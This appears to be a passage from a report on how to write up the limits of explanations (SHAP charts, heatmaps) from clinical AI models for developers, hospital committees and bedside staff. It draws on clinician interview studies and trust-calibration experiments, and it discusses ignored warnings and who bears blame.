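The usable sentences are longer, and the team can't write the first two without running the tests. This may be the template's main benefit, since a developer who has tested nothing will struggle to fill it in convincingly.

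### Three readers

The technical file is for whoever has to reproduce or repair the explanation, and bedside staff should not have to open it. It must contain all nine fields in full, along with the code, the list of background patients and the counts behind every percentage.

The hospital's purchasing or safety committee has to decide whether to show the explanation, to whom and until when. One page is enough if it covers the purpose, the user evidence, the subgroups and the retest date. The committee also needs to see which fields are marked "not tested". Clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues found the AUC hard to apply and wanted figures tied to treatment decisions, such as the number of false positives, so the committee's page should use the same kind of figure.

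The clinician's screen has room for a line or two. For the ward model, it could say, "This chart compares the patient with ward patients in 2025. The bars show what moved the estimate, not what to treat." For a patient on dialysis, the software should hide the chart and explain why. Radiologists don't see the X-ray model's heatmap, so the note about it belongs in the review software. It could say, "Red marks the areas that affected the model's output, but not what in those areas mattered. To find out, edit the X-ray and rerun the model."

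The interviews support keeping this line practical. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the same 16 interviews, found that clinicians cared more about how to interpret and act on an output than about how the model worked. They wanted to know where it applied and how much weight to give it against their own judgment. The AI experts were more concerned with performance figures and technical characteristics.

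Of the three documents they saw, the interviewees liked the first page of a Model Facts label best and a more technical model card least. They wanted a short summary inside the clinical software, with more detail available on request. But they wanted the label to add facts about the training patients, including who had been left out, so they could judge whether the patient in front of them was similar.

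The intensive-care staff interviewed by Rahman and colleagues had similar wishes. Seven of the 14 wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, and six wanted to see how certain the prediction was and whether it might be biased. One senior doctor would trust a tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or dose. A purpose field should likewise state what a tool should and should not be used for.

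These preferences come from 22 clinicians, all from specialist hospitals or intensive care. Before using a line, a team should ask clinicians what a particular chart means rather than whether the wording is clear, because clinicians can overestimate how well they understand an explanation, as the ophthalmologists did in the review by Ud Din and colleagues.

### Does stating the limits change anything?

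Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested disclosure on 418 members of the British public. Each person read one of five introductions, then rated 15 predictions about skin lesions from an AI that displayed a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. One introduction had no example predictions, and three had two examples each (both confident, both unconfident, or one of each). The fifth had one of each plus a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction and the map.

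The warning didn't make people more sceptical. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the predictions averaged 0.73 among those who read it and 0.67 among those who saw no examples, a statistically significant difference. People who saw one example of each kind without the warning averaged about 0.71, which wasn't significantly different from 0.73. The higher trust may therefore have come mostly from the examples.

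Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration, the gap between a person's trust and the AI's performance. They compared trust in individual predictions with six measures of performance. On three of the six, calibration differed significantly between people who read the warning and those who saw no examples. The introduction explained about 3% of the variation in calibration, while the set of 15 cases a person happened to see explained about 31%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with real cases matters more than information given in advance.

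This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of experience. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 0.70, whatever they see. People whose AI predictions were right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and those whose predictions were right 50% of the time would be off by 0.20, although nobody had learned anything. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%. There was also no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, perhaps because participants didn't find out which predictions were right.

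More specific information has had better results. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), 225 people worked on three kinds of task, and some were told how well the AI performed on particular subgroups of cases. This helped them correct its failures and rely on it where it was more accurate than they were. The skin-lesion warning applied to the AI in general, so people couldn't use it to tell which of the 15 predictions to doubt.

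Evidence on clinicians is thin. The most relevant experiment tested hiding doubtful predictions instead of warning about them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Some saw all of the AI's predictions. For others, the software replaced most of the wrong ones with the message "the model defers to you". On the conditions where the AI was nearly always wrong, the results were:

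| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False alarms | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians missed more disease than without any AI. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the 35% rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although all had confirmed beforehand that they understood it did not indicate whether the condition was present. The message that replaces the ward chart for dialysis patients should therefore add that the missing chart is no reason to think the risk is low.

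The researchers knew the right answers when they chose which predictions to hide. A real tool would have to guess which predictions are wrong. It can apply a simple rule such as "on dialysis" much more reliably.

A statement of overall accuracy may also help, but its effect is hard to isolate. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. According to the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the intervention combined the language model's general accuracy with a colour-coded confidence rating for each case. The trial therefore can't show which part caused any effect. General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough, since *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

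None of these studies tested whether a sentence about the limits of a SHAP chart or heatmap changes what clinicians decide. A hospital could test this in its simulated study by adding another group of clinicians who see the explanation with that sentence.

### Ignored warnings and shifted blame

The Dutch clinicians expected colleagues to skip or forget disclaimers, and some thought the same would happen with pop-ups. Several AI experts preferred software that would refuse patients outside its intended range. Some clinicians objected to a strict age limit, because a fit 72-year-old may be healthier than many people in their sixties. One said he would enter an age of 70 for a vigorous 80-year-old to see how the output changed. If he did this with the ward model, the age bar would be calculated for a 70-year-old, although the patient is 80.

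People will probably ignore many warnings, so a hospital shouldn't depend on them for safety. Most of the statement is useful even if no clinician reads it. The committee can use the subgroup results to restrict the display, and someone has to check the explanation again by the retest date. Where the software can detect a limit, as with dialysis or an old lab value, it should hide the chart or mark the value. The line on the screen is for limits the software can't detect.

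The more serious objection is that a warning lets the developer or hospital blame the clinician. She is responsible for the decision, but most of the clinicians Mingels and colleagues interviewed said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess an AI system. They relied on developers and their institutions to do it, and had little legal or organisational guidance. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician's presence counts as real oversight only if she has the knowledge and attention to judge the output, the authority to reject it and an opportunity to intervene.

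The written limits of an explanation should only require checks that the user can do. A nurse can follow "Check that the lactate is from today" in a few seconds, but she can't follow the common instruction "The user must verify the explanation before relying on it", because that would mean testing faithfulness at the bedside. If a limit requires such a test, the developer or the hospital should run it.

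A dated statement with a named reviewer can also make it harder to shift blame. Suppose the committee records in March that the chart is unstable for dialysis patients but leaves it on the screen, and in September the chart misleads a nurse about one of these patients. An investigator could then see that the committee knew about the problem and that the nurse had no way of knowing.
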